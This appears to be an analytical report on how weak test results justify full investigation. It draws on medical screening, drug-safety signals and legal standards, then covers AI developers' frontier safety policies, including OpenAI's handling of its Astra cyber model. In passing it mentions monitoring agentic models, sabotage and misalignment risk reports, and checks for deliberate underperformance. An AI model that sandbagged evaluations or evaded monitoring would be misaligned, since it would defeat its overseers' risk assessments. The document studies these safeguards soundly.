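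If the errors are independent, and the evaluation has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the staged policy costs 9.42 per model, which is more than the 6.64 with a perfect evaluation but less than half the cost of doing nothing. Böttcher and Felder also show that the order of two tests affects what they cost but not what a decision maker learns from them. If the developer ran the full evaluation first and the cheap test second, and added safeguards only after two positives, it would catch the same dangerous models but run 1,000 full evaluations instead of 116.

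A more accurate evaluation isn't always worth its extra cost. For the flagged model, an evaluation that costs 15 and has 10% false positive and false negative rates has a total expected cost of about 39, slightly below the perfect evaluation's 40. At a probability of 30%, the cheaper evaluation's total would be 52, and the perfect one would be clearly better. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, discuss this choice for regulators, who under European Union law may not impose burdens that clearly outweigh their benefits. They compare three ways to test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In the cheapest, evaluators give the model heavy hints, so if it fails, the result is informative, but if it succeeds, that is only a weak sign of risk. They suggest a regulator might require the cheap test first and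 the more realistic, more expensive ones only if there are signs of higher risk.

The table also treats the evaluation as pass or fail. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that many tests give a score, and that the best cut-off for a positive result depends on the prior probability. Doctors who treat the error rates as fixed test too little. If a developer's evaluation gives a score, the range of prior probabilities at which it is worth running may therefore be somewhat wider than the table shows.

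### The numbers are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows p, L or C. Even in medicine, which has a long record of treatment outcomes, the estimates disagree badly. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, report that calculations support treating one form of tuberculosis once its probability reaches 2–3%, while most physicians say they would wait for 20–50%. One possible reason is that doctors mind harm they cause more than harm they allow. If so, the gap is partly a disagreement about values, which better data wouldn't resolve.

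But the developer doesn't need exact numbers, only enough to know which side of a threshold it is on. In the running example with a perfect evaluation, evaluating the flagged model remains the best choice if any one of these changes while the others stay the same:

- L falls from 1,000 to as little as 258, or rises without limit.
- C falls from 100 to 48, or rises without limit.
- k rises from 40 to 84.
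- The prior is anywhere between 0.5% and 14%.

The decision not to evaluate untested models is more fragile, because it reverses if L is above 2,000, only twice the assumed figure. A developer unsure of its numbers should therefore be more confident that flagged models deserve a full evaluation than that unflagged ones don't.

A developer can also ask how large L, the loss from missing a capability, would have to be to justify a test. One of the most thorough kinds of capability study is a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that one such trial cost $1.9 million, with 153 participants working in a laboratory over eight weeks. If the trial were a perfect evaluation, and the model had a 15.5% chance of having the capability, running it would be better than doing nothing as long as L was more than about $12 million.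 At a 2% chance, L would have to be more than $95 million. Few people would put the loss from a serious biological attack as low as either figure.

METR says, though, that finding skilled people is harder than finding the funds, and that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Axios reports that some outside testers now get days where they used to get weeks. A developer that counted only the bill would badly underestimate k, which should also account for a delayed release and for other evaluations the same people could have done. But METR notes that adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there, so sharing a trial between several models lowers k for each.

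L also depends on whether the developer can correct a mistake. METR proposes running trials about twice a year instead of before every release, and tightening safeguards later if a trial shows a problem. It proposes this only for releases that can be reversed, which excludes models whose weights anyone can download. If being able to tighten safeguards later cut L from 1,000 to 200, the testing threshold would rise from 4% to 20%, and the flagged model would no longer justify its own evaluation.

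The calculation remains imprecise. Mougan and colleagues call weighing an evaluation's informational value against its burden an open challenge, and say it will always require some judgement about values. That seems right. But a developer that refuses to estimate L and C still guesses at them whenever it decides which models to evaluate.

### When the possible loss is enormous

If missing a capability could kill millions of people, L is so large that k/L is almost zero, and every test seems worth running on every model. Some economists put the stakes this high. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that the values people normally place on their lives imply that each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even without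 counting future generations.

With a perfect evaluation, the objection is correct only when L exceeds about 17,700, because only then does a model that tests negative also deserve a full evaluation. If L is 5,000, the developer should evaluate any model that hasn't taken the first-stage test. But a negative result on that test lowers the probability to about 0.2%, where evaluation isn't worthwhile, so the staged policy costs 14.64 per model, compared with 40 for evaluating every model.

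If the full evaluation is imperfect, a very large L can make it better to add safeguards without evaluating. Suppose that L is 100,000 and that the full evaluation has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Evaluating is then the best choice only when the probability that the model has the capability is between about 0.05% and 1.1%. An untested model, at 2%, is above that range, so the developer should add safeguards without waiting for an evaluation that might wrongly clear it. A negative on the first-stage test would bring the model into the range, so in this case a negative, rather than a positive, would lead to the full evaluation.

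A developer that can't run every worthwhile test should still start with the flagged models, because a perfect evaluation of a flagged model prevents nearly eight times as much expected loss as one of an unflagged model, however large L is.

### Evidence, belief and action

Deborah Mayo's blog post *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) describes three questions that the statistician Richard Royall separated: what to believe, how to act, and whether the data are evidence of some claim. The division fits the flagged model well, although Mayo thinks it sounds sensible only "at first". Royall measures evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is nine here. Deciding what to believe also requires the prior, and deciding what to do requires both the prior and the costs.

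A developer can calculate whether to run a full evaluation without defining "evidence", so both sides of the dispute over that word can cite the calculation as support. Achinstein could say that the developer has a reason to investigate without having evidence, and a defender of the incremental view could reply that the reason came from the rise in probability.

Neither definition identifies which models are worth a full evaluation. With the original costs and a perfect evaluation, a model from a class with a prior of 5% is worth evaluating even with no earlier test result. A model that tests positive when the prior is 0.1% is not, although the result is evidence on the incremental view. A model from the original class that tests positive twice, with independent errors, has a 62% probability of being dangerous. That meets Achinstein's threshold but is just above the testing range, so the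 developer should skip the evaluation and add the safeguards.

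## How medicine, drug safety and law investigate on less than even odds

Doctors, drug regulators and police officers routinely investigate possibilities that are probably false. All three have had to decide how weak a sign can be and still justify a closer look, and an account of evidence should make sense of what they do.

### Referring patients at a 3% risk of cancer

Family doctors in England use *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026) to decide which patients to send for urgent cancer tests. The guideline comes from NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the National Health Service (NHS). For example, doctors should refer anyone aged 40 or over who coughs up blood for no known reason. NICE bases rules like this on a single threshold. A symptom justifies an urgent referral if at least 3% of the patients who have it turn out to have cancer.

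The previous guideline had no single threshold, and few of its recommendations corresponded to a risk below 5%. The new guideline's development group wanted to improve diagnosis, so it chose a lower figure, 3%, after considering the expense and the clinical drawbacks. In a later reply to comments, NICE's *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table* describes the threshold as a pragmatic consensus. Nobody seems to have derived it from a formula, but if hospital tests were always right, a 3% threshold would imply that missing a cancer is about 33 times as bad as investigating one patient, compared with 20 times as bad at a 5% threshold.

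NICE's exceptions fit this reasoning. It did not apply the 3% threshold to tests that family doctors can routinely order, such as blood tests and chest X-rays. A smoker or former smoker aged 40 or over needs only one unexplained symptom, such as a cough or tiredness, to get an urgent chest X-ray, and a suspicious X-ray leads to a referral. So a symptom can justify a cheap investigation even when it is too weak to justify an expensive one. NICE also went below 3% for children and young people, but did not give a figure.

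Most referrals are false alarms. According to NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Time Statistics* (2025), doctors made 308,636 referrals in July 2025. About 6% of these patients had cancer, and hospitals ruled it out for 93%. The share with cancer varied widely by type:

| Suspected cancer | Patients given an answer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Urological (except testicular) | 22,564 | 20.2% |
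| Lung | 5,700 | 18.2% |
| Breast | 53,820 | 8.2% |
| Skin | 76,270 | 5.2% |
| Lower gastrointestinal | 48,091 | 4.2% |
| Gynaecological | 30,019 | 2.7% |
| Children's | 1,234 | 0.3% |

The overall share should be above 3%, because 3% is the lowest risk that justifies a referral. The gynaecological figure is therefore surprising. Either doctors refer some women whose risk is below the threshold, or some symptoms predict cancer less well than NICE's evidence suggested.

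Fewer than 60% of patients who have cancer get an answer within 28 days, compared with nearly 80% of those who don't. NHS England says this is because doctors can often rule cancer out with a first test but may need several to confirm it.

### Women recalled after breast screening

Screening looks for cancer in people without symptoms, so the prior is lower. In 2024–25 the NHS screened 2.15 million women for breast cancer and found it in 9 out of every 1,000 (NHS England, *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high*, 2026). The year before, it called back 68,664 women for further checks, and 16,677 of them (24%) had cancer (NHS England, *Record breast screening level as NHS campaign urges millions more*, 2025). In the Dutch programme, the share was 29% in 2019 (*Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*).

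An abnormal mammogram in England therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by roughly 30. That is a much stronger sign than the first-stage positive in the running example, which multiplies the odds by nine. But it is still a weak positive, because three out of four recalled women don't have cancer.

Doctors take tissue samples (biopsies) at even lower probabilities. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, describe the scale radiologists use to grade breast images. If the chance of cancer is 2% or less, they usually repeat the scan a few months later. Above 2%, the usual next step is a biopsy. At one hospital, 44.5% of the 2,433 abnormalities that doctors biopsied were in the lowest grade above 2%, and about 9% of those were cancer.

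False alarms are the most common harm of breast screening, and the worry they cause can last up to three years, according to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results*. They can also put women off later tests. Wang and colleagues cite an American analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings, in which 77% of women came back after a correct all-clear but only 61% after a false alarm that required a follow-up scan. Another study found that returns dropped by only about 3%, but the women who stayed away after a false alarm had about three times the odds of a cancer appearing between screenings. A calculation that considers one test at a time leaves out this effect on later screening.

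Overdiagnosis is a different problem, in which screening finds a real cancer that would never have caused the woman any trouble. A more accurate test for cancer doesn't help, because the diagnosis is correct. The follow-up tests show whether she has cancer, but she needs to know whether it would harm her if left untreated.

Estimates of how often overdiagnosis happens vary widely. Queen Mary University of London's *Benefits of NHS Breast Screening Programme outweigh the small risk of overdiagnosis* reports an English study that put it at 3.7% of the cancers found by screening. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* adds that the study's figure was 9.5% before the researchers adjusted for differences between women who choose screening and women who don't. 2 Minute Medicine's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates not as high as estimated previously* gives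 an American estimate of 15.4%, and the review *Mammographic screening* found published figures from 0 to 54%. If the 3.7% estimate is right, about 700 of the women whose cancers the NHS found in 2024–25 were overdiagnosed. If the American estimate of 15.4% applied to England, the number would be about 3,000.

Screening also misses some cancers. About 3 in 1,000 women with a normal result develop breast cancer before their next appointment three years later, although *Breast screening information for women diagnosed with breast cancer between screening appointments* says that most of these cancers are new.

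### What counts as a signal that a drug is harmful

Companies usually test a new drug on a few thousand people before it goes on sale, which is too few to reveal rare reactions. If a drug harms 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of producing no cases. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a drug has caused harm.

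Drug safety investigators call a possible problem a "signal". The World Health Organization's 2002 definition covers reported information about a possible causal link between a drug and a harmful event, when the link is unknown or poorly documented. *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010), a report from CIOMS, an international council of medical science organisations, defines a signal more broadly. Its definition includes information from any source that suggests a new link, or a new aspect of a known one, and that someone has judged "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". Investigators may then verify the signal, refute it or leave it indeterminate.

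Unlike Achinstein's definition and the incremental view, the CIOMS definition classifies information partly by what it justifies doing. It gives no probability threshold for "sufficient", and no single threshold would make sense, because possible liver failure deserves checking at a lower probability than a possible headache.

Large databases receive several hundred thousand reports a year, so regulators use statistics to decide which ones to look at. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 20 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention hepatitis, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports about other drugs. The shares are 2% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 4. A widely used rule flags a drug and a reaction if:

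- there are at least three reports of the two together;
- the ratio is at least 2; and
- the chi-squared statistic, which is larger when chance is a worse explanation of the difference, is at least 4.

Here chi-squared is about 43, so the rule flags the drug for hepatitis.

The ratio compares reports about one drug with reports about others, so it is not a likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that the drug causes hepatitis. To work out how far a flag should raise the probability that the drug is the cause, a regulator would also need to know how often the rule flags harmless drugs.

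*Safety assessment of rosuvastatin-fenofibrate combination in the treatment of hyperlipidemia* applied looser cut-offs to reports about two cholesterol drugs taken together, and flagged 68 reactions. Of these, 40 (59%) were already on the drugs' labels, including nausea and diarrhoea, which a cut-off of 2 would have missed because their ratios were 1.5 and 1.7. Among the 28 that weren't on the labels, a type of anaemia that kidney disease causes had a ratio of 48, but the patients may well have had kidney disease already.

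The 59% is not the share of new flags that later prove correct. That share is hard to establish because, as *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* points out, there is no generally accepted standard for telling true signals from false ones. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* lists many flaws in the reports. Doctors don't report most reactions they could, some cases appear twice, publicity about a drug prompts more reports, and nobody knows how many people took the drug without trouble.

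Regulators have a separate standard for acting. The US Food and Drug Administration can add a warning to a label when there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", a phrase that *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* considers open to interpretation. In practice, regulators often use the same material to investigate and to act. About two thirds of the agency's major safety actions in 2009, including drug withdrawals, relied on individual case reports. Under the European process outlined in *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, regulators can also order a new study or continue routine monitoring alone.

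### The ladder of legal standards

American law has different standards for different steps in a case:

| Step | Standard | How probable the claim must be |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting a fact at trial | Relevance | No minimum, but the fact must change the probability |
| Stopping someone briefly | Reasonable suspicion | Less than for probable cause |
| Searching or arresting someone | Probable cause | A "fair probability" |
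| Civil verdict | Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not |
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Much higher, with no official figure |

The first standard comes from Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. This is almost exactly the incremental view. A judge can still exclude relevant evidence for other reasons, such as unfair prejudice to the jury.

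The standard for a police stop, reasonable suspicion, comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). A detective in Cleveland watched two men repeatedly walk up to a shop window and look in. He suspected they were planning a robbery, patted them down and found guns. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the detective could point to specific facts, not just a hunch. Courts are reluctant to put a number on reasonable suspicion, and a guide for California police and prosecutors from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office (2008) quotes a federal appeals court's remark that it "defies precise definition".

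*Texas v. Brown* (1983) concerned an officer who saw an opaque balloon in a car and seized it because drug dealers often use balloons as packaging. According to a lawyer at the US Supreme Court hearing, a Texas court had ruled that the officer needed to know what was inside. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Rehnquist wrote that probable cause doesn't require a belief to be "correct or more likely true than false". Only four of the nine justices joined that opinion, but Lee (2020), in *Probable Cause with Teeth*, finds that many lower courts have repeated the remark as if it were settled law. The legal publisher Nolo calls the word "probable" in "probable cause" a misnomer.

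The Court went further in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003). Police found cocaine in a car with three men, none of whom would say whose it was. The Court held that the police had probable cause to arrest one of them, Pringle, because any or all of the three might have been involved. If only one was involved, and nothing else set them apart, the probability for each was one third. Like the detective who suspects everyone with a key, the police had reason to investigate all three.

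Goldberg (2013), in *Getting Beyond Intuition*, gives the usual reasons for not putting numbers on probable cause. A vague standard lets officers use their experience, and a percentage would suggest more precision than they have. Goldberg thinks these advantages nearly disappear in some cases. Drug-sniffing dogs seem to be such a case, since a dog is in effect a test with a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Yet in *Florida v. Harris* (2013) the Supreme Court declined to require police to produce records of how often a dog had been right in the field.

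### When 96% is not enough

A high probability can also fall short of what the law requires. Roush's *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* describes a prison yard where a camera films 24 of 25 prisoners attacking a guard while the other stands apart. All 25 are dressed alike and facing away from the camera, and nobody will talk. The probability that any given prisoner took part is 96%, but a court would be unlikely to convict any of them. Yet people tend to think eyewitness testimony would be enough, even if it made guilt only 95% probable.

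Roush explains this with likelihoods. Suppose a court convicted anyone from a group in which more than 95% were guilty. This rule would convict every guilty prisoner, but it would also convict the innocent one if he were on trial. As a test of an individual prisoner, its detection rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so its likelihood ratio is 1. By contrast, the first-stage positive in the running example has a likelihood ratio of nine but a probability of only 15.5%.

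The philosopher David Papineau objects that refusing to convict has worse results on average. In Roush's example, convicting an innocent person is 20 times as bad as convicting a guilty one is good, so the expected value of convicting each prisoner is 0.16 and that of acquitting him is −0.96. She replies that prosecutors choose whom to put on trial, so if courts convicted on this basis, an innocent person's only protection would be the prosecutor's choice. This is a good reason for courts to be cautious, though it concerns how far to trust prosecutors as well as the quality of the evidence.

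Neither of the two main definitions of evidence explains why the court would acquit in this case. Roush acknowledges that the film raises the probability that each prisoner is guilty, so on the incremental view it is evidence against each one. It arguably meets Achinstein's standard too, since 96% is far above one half and each attacker's actions help explain what the film shows. Reiss's idea of a warrant explains the acquittal better, because nobody has ruled out the obvious rival explanation, that the prisoner on trial is the one who stood apart. But the film would be ample reason to question all 25 prisoners and look for traces of the attack on their clothes.

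### What the professions call a weak result

Achinstein could cite the CIOMS report, which says that statistical methods are meant to help find signals, "not provide evidence of causality". He could also point out that doctors refer patients for "suspected" cancer. A defender of the incremental view could cite Rule 401, under which a fact can be relevant evidence even if it falls far short of proving the case. Achinstein might answer that the rule only determines what a jury may hear.

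The vocabulary isn't consistent enough to decide the matter. The same CIOMS report has a section on assessing the "strength of evidence" for unverified signals. Researchers have also had to coin a narrower term, "signals of disproportionate reporting", for purely statistical flags. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a surge of papers reporting such flags and warns against overinterpreting them.

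Medicine, drug safety and law nearly always set a lower standard for starting an investigation than for reaching a conclusion, and a probability of one half matters mainly in civil verdicts. This fits the view that reasons to investigate differ from reasons to believe. It doesn't show that the probability of a hypothesis is irrelevant to whether to investigate it, since NICE's threshold is itself a probability and CIOMS requires "sufficient likelihood".

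### The cost to people wrongly flagged

A low standard for investigating is easiest to defend when the investigation does little harm to the people it clears. A chest X-ray takes a few minutes, but a biopsy can cause bleeding or infection, and an arrest can cause someone to lose their job. The law partly allows for this by requiring stronger evidence for a search than for a brief stop. Medicine is less consistent, since radiologists recommend biopsies at a lower probability than family doctors require for urgent referrals.

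False alarms may also fall mostly on one group. Lee points to African Americans whom police arrested for things that would rarely get a white person into trouble, and argues that the law should be clearer about how certain an officer must be. If officers suspect Black people more readily, they will stop and search more innocent Black people even though the written standard is the same for everyone, and a vague standard makes this harder to detect.

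The NHS counts its false alarms, so anyone can check whether it is reasonable to recall four women to find one cancer. Courts, by contrast, see a skewed sample of searches. A defendant can ask a judge to exclude drugs that the police found illegally, but someone whose search turned up nothing has no evidence to exclude and rarely goes to court. Judges therefore mostly hear about suspicions that turned out to be right, which makes it easy to overestimate how reliable a weak sign is.

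## How AI developers' rules turn a first test into a full evaluation

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve AI developers that have published rules for managing severe risks from their models. These rules typically define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Finding out whether a model has reached a threshold can take weeks of expert work, so developers need a way to decide when to run a full evaluation.

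Most of these rules use two triggers. The first starts a cheap test and the second starts the full evaluation. A trigger can be a date, an amount of computing power, a test score or somebody's decision. A high score on hacking tasks is a sign that a model can hack. The passing of six months may also be a good reason to test again, even though it isn't a sign of anything in particular.

### Scores that can lead to a deep dive

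OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to the running example. The latest published version is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and it sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them even during development. The procedure has four steps:

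1. Before release, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, along with anything that affects how to interpret them.
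3. The group finds that the model has crossed the capability threshold, finds that it hasn't, or asks for a "deep dive". This can include laboratory studies, outside evaluators, and experts who try to get dangerous help from the model.
4. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

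The group can add safeguards at once, do nothing, or evaluate first, the same three choices as in the cost calculation. When a score is above the indicative threshold, the group uses its own judgement and doesn't have to order a deep dive, although OpenAI mentions taking no further action only for models whose scores stay below the threshold.

OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall". Recall is another name for the detection rate, and precision is the share of positives that are correct. The first-stage test in the running example has a recall of 90% but a precision of only 15.5%. Raising its precision to 90% would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.2%. Recall is easier to improve, and OpenAI tries to do so by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and giving it the best available tools. Even then, OpenAI treats the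 result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to show how the company complies with Californian and European law, is more explicit about what a high score means. It says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that the model has reached it. The same is true of the first-stage test in the running example.

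OpenAI needs only indicator evidence to start a deep dive. What it needs to declare a threshold crossed is less clear. The framework calls for a holistic judgement of all the evidence without saying how probable a crossing must be, and OpenAI has sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the clearer structure of version 2 but complains that its sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

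A second purpose of deep dives is to check the automated tests. OpenAI says it needs automated tests to keep up with frequent releases and "periodic deeper dives" to validate them. If it ran deep dives only on flagged models, it would learn about false alarms but not about dangerous models the tests missed. Measuring the detection rate requires full evaluations of some unflagged models too, but only 2 of the 884 unflagged models in the running example are dangerous. A developer with a handful of models a year can't estimate a rate that low by sampling. It would do better to look for other signs of a miss, such as users finding abilities that the tests missed.

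### What happened with Astra

OpenAI used its procedure most publicly in August 2026. After a few days of tests on an upcoming model called Astra, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

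Without waiting for a full evaluation, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, monitored the model whenever it worked as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. The cost calculation treated safeguards and evaluation as alternatives, but OpenAI used both. Temporary safeguards reduce the expected loss while the evaluation is under way, and the developer can lift them if the result is negative. But they also use resources, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

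The full evaluation, which OpenAI describes in *Path to Astra* (2026), followed much the same steps Reiss recommends for ruling out rival explanations. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws nobody had known about.

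Another possible explanation was that Astra was good at exploiting flaws that someone pointed out, but not at finding them in well-protected systems. Experts therefore tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with extra safeguards, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports.

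The expert tests that OpenAI describes are a much better basis for a conclusion than the first set of scores. They cover one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" systems, so the conclusion still involves some extrapolation. That seems reasonable, since both are among the harder targets. Nobody outside the company can tell how probable the Critical level was on 7 August, so it is unclear whether the first result was a weak positive or a strong one.

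The case also exposed a gap in the rules. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

### Alarms that go off early

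Google sets the threshold for its first-stage tests below the capability level it is worried about. Its framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced these levels, it promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to detect that a model was approaching one before it got there. In the February 2025 version, Google gave these tests an "alert threshold", a score indicating that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

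An alert may therefore be strong evidence that a model is getting close to a critical level but only weak evidence that it has reached it. Even someone who accepts Achinstein's definition could count the alert as evidence for the first claim but not for the second. It is sensible to design an alarm this way because safeguards take time to build, and a warning that became convincing only when the model was dangerous would come too late.

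Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reports that the model passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level. The alert led Google to speed up its work on safeguards, because the company thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months.

Google originally said it would apply a mitigation plan once a model passed the early-warning tests. Later versions of its framework added more analysis between the tests and the response. Google DeepMind (2025) describes broader assessments that build on the early warnings by identifying risks systematically, analysing the model's capabilities in detail and finally deciding explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) adds "tracked capability levels" in some areas. According to *Google raises security to level 2+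 for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), these are below the critical levels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the tracked and critical levels separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers outside testing and whether the model deliberately underperformed.

A company may be able to show early on that a model has passed a lower, tracked level, even while the evidence about the critical level is still weak. But the lower level only helps if reaching it has consequences of its own, such as tighter security, rather than just serving as an alert.

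### Four times the computing power, or six months

Anthropic used a different kind of trigger until February 2026. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first carried out a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had a full evaluation. There were two ways to qualify:

- The model represented at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute".
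- Six months' worth of improvements from further training and better methods of use had accumulated.

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a full evaluation when neither condition was met. If neither condition was met and the officer did not order an evaluation, the policy required no further testing of the model.

Effective compute counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in training methods, which are measured by how much a developer would have had to scale up the old model to get the same gain. Anthropic planned to estimate it from a weighted combination of automated tests in areas relevant to the risks. The trigger was therefore partly a test score, but it measured general progress, so a fourfold increase didn't show whether the model had become better at biology or at hacking.

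Comparing each new model with the last fully evaluated one stopped small improvements from adding up unnoticed. If each model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the first three would have stayed below the limit, at up to 3.4 times the compute of the last fully evaluated model. The fourth, at about 5.1 times, would have needed a full evaluation. If Anthropic had compared each model only with the one before it, none of the four would have needed one.

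The full evaluation then started from the opposite presumption to OpenAI's deep dive. Anthropic had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, and if it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having reached it. This stage therefore required a warrant for safety, whereas the first test required only that the model show no sign of danger.

Anthropic explained part of the timing. The first version of the policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. In an explanation from that October, which is still on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026), the company said a longer interval would avoid rushed and lower-quality attempts to bring out what a model can do. This is a good reason to allow enough time for each evaluation, because a rushed one with high error rates may not be worth running. But it doesn't show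 that a model is unlikely to become dangerous within six months, and the policy contains no argument for choosing a factor of four over three or five.

### Reports on a schedule

Thresholds became harder to apply as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

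Later that month, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which dropped the preliminary assessment. The current version, 3.4, has been in force since 8 July 2026. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. An internal model is automatically covered if Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

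Between reports, two events can trigger a separate analysis. One is the public release of a model that Anthropic considers significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The other is a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models. In that case, the company has 30 days to publish. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway, they need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

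The new policy has no equivalent of the fourfold rule. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, rather than rely on test scores, but doesn't commit to meeting this standard unilaterally. The argument can be fairly simple when a risk is "merely plausible", but must be more thorough when the risk is harder to rule out. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) follows this approach. It addresses misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, through a chain of claims that various problems are "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely".

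The advantage of regular reports over a first-stage test is that a model can be examined carefully without failing anything first. Anthropic can also analyse similar models together, which reduces the work per model. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer check the trigger. Anyone with the test results could have worked out whether effective compute had gone up fourfold, but whether a model is "significantly more capable" is left to Anthropic's reasonable judgement. A released model that falls just short of this description might wait up to six months to be covered in a Risk Report, although Anthropic also publishes a shorter safety document, called a system card, with new models.

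### General ability as a warning sign

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) has two separate stages. The first is a "leading indicator assessment", in which Microsoft runs standard benchmarks on its most advanced models. These benchmarks test general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, that Microsoft regards as forerunners of dangerous ones. It runs them during and after initial training, before release, and then at least every six months.

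A model that shows frontier-level ability gets a deeper assessment of whether it could give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act autonomously in dangerous ways. The assessment rates each capability as low, medium, high or critical. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then decide on the model's release based on the results and a recommendation.

Microsoft's first stage measures danger less directly than OpenAI's does. A high score in scientific reasoning makes it more likely that a model can help with a biological weapon, but also with harmless work such as a chemistry degree. Nearly every leading model will score well, so the false-alarm rate is bound to be high. But the test should miss few dangerous models, because one that reasons poorly about science is unlikely to be much help with a weapon.

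This is a reasonable trade-off if the company can examine every model that passes. It works less well for narrow models. A system built specifically to design proteins might do badly on a test of general reasoning but still help someone make a toxin, and a company that relied only on general benchmarks could miss it.

### A full assessment whatever the first test shows

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. So a resource trigger determines which models are subject to the rules before anyone has tested them for a dangerous capability.

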